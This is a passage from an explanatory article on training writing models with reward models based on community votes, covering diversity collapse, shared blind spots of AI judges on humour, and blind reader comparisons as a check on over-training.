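These methods may still miss the kinds of sameness that readers notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories' openings and emotional arcs became less varied even in models trained to preserve diversity. A story about a bear prince and one set underwater could both open with a line of dialogue and move from fear to hope.

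### Several judges and new readers

Using several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. In the best-of-16 example without the blind spot, averaging three reward models with unrelated errors would raise the average quality of the pick from 1.25 to about 1.53. But if all three learned from Reddit votes and overrate twists, averaging won't remove that error.

Language models seem to share some blind spots about humour. One person who read about the GPT-4.1 experiment gave another model, o4-mini, stricter instructions and got a joke about finding one's family history in a sourdough starter, which the reader could not understand. GPT-4o and Claude still rated it funnier than the top joke of all time on r/CleanJokes, and Gemini rated it only slightly below that joke. A panel of these three models would probably have approved it.

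A more reliable check is to ask new readers, after each stage of training, to choose between a text from the new model and one from the previous model, shown without scores or labels. If the reward keeps rising while readers start to prefer the older model, training has gone too far. With 400 comparisons, each on a different prompt, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Developers can also train the reward model on the readers' choices, which cover the kind of text it is most likely to score wrongly.

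Tikhonov and Ivanov's competition win offers some support for this approach, since they used people's choices between AI-written jokes to guide their selection. But selecting jokes differs from training a model to write them, and the win alone doesn't show how much the selection helped.

As of late 2026, little published evidence shows how independent readers judge the work of models trained to write using community scores. Chung and colleagues' study comes closest. Xia and colleagues had people judge the stories, but did not train a writing model and used few community scores. Zhang and colleagues trained writing models on a large set of crowd ratings, but used GPT-4 to judge their output.
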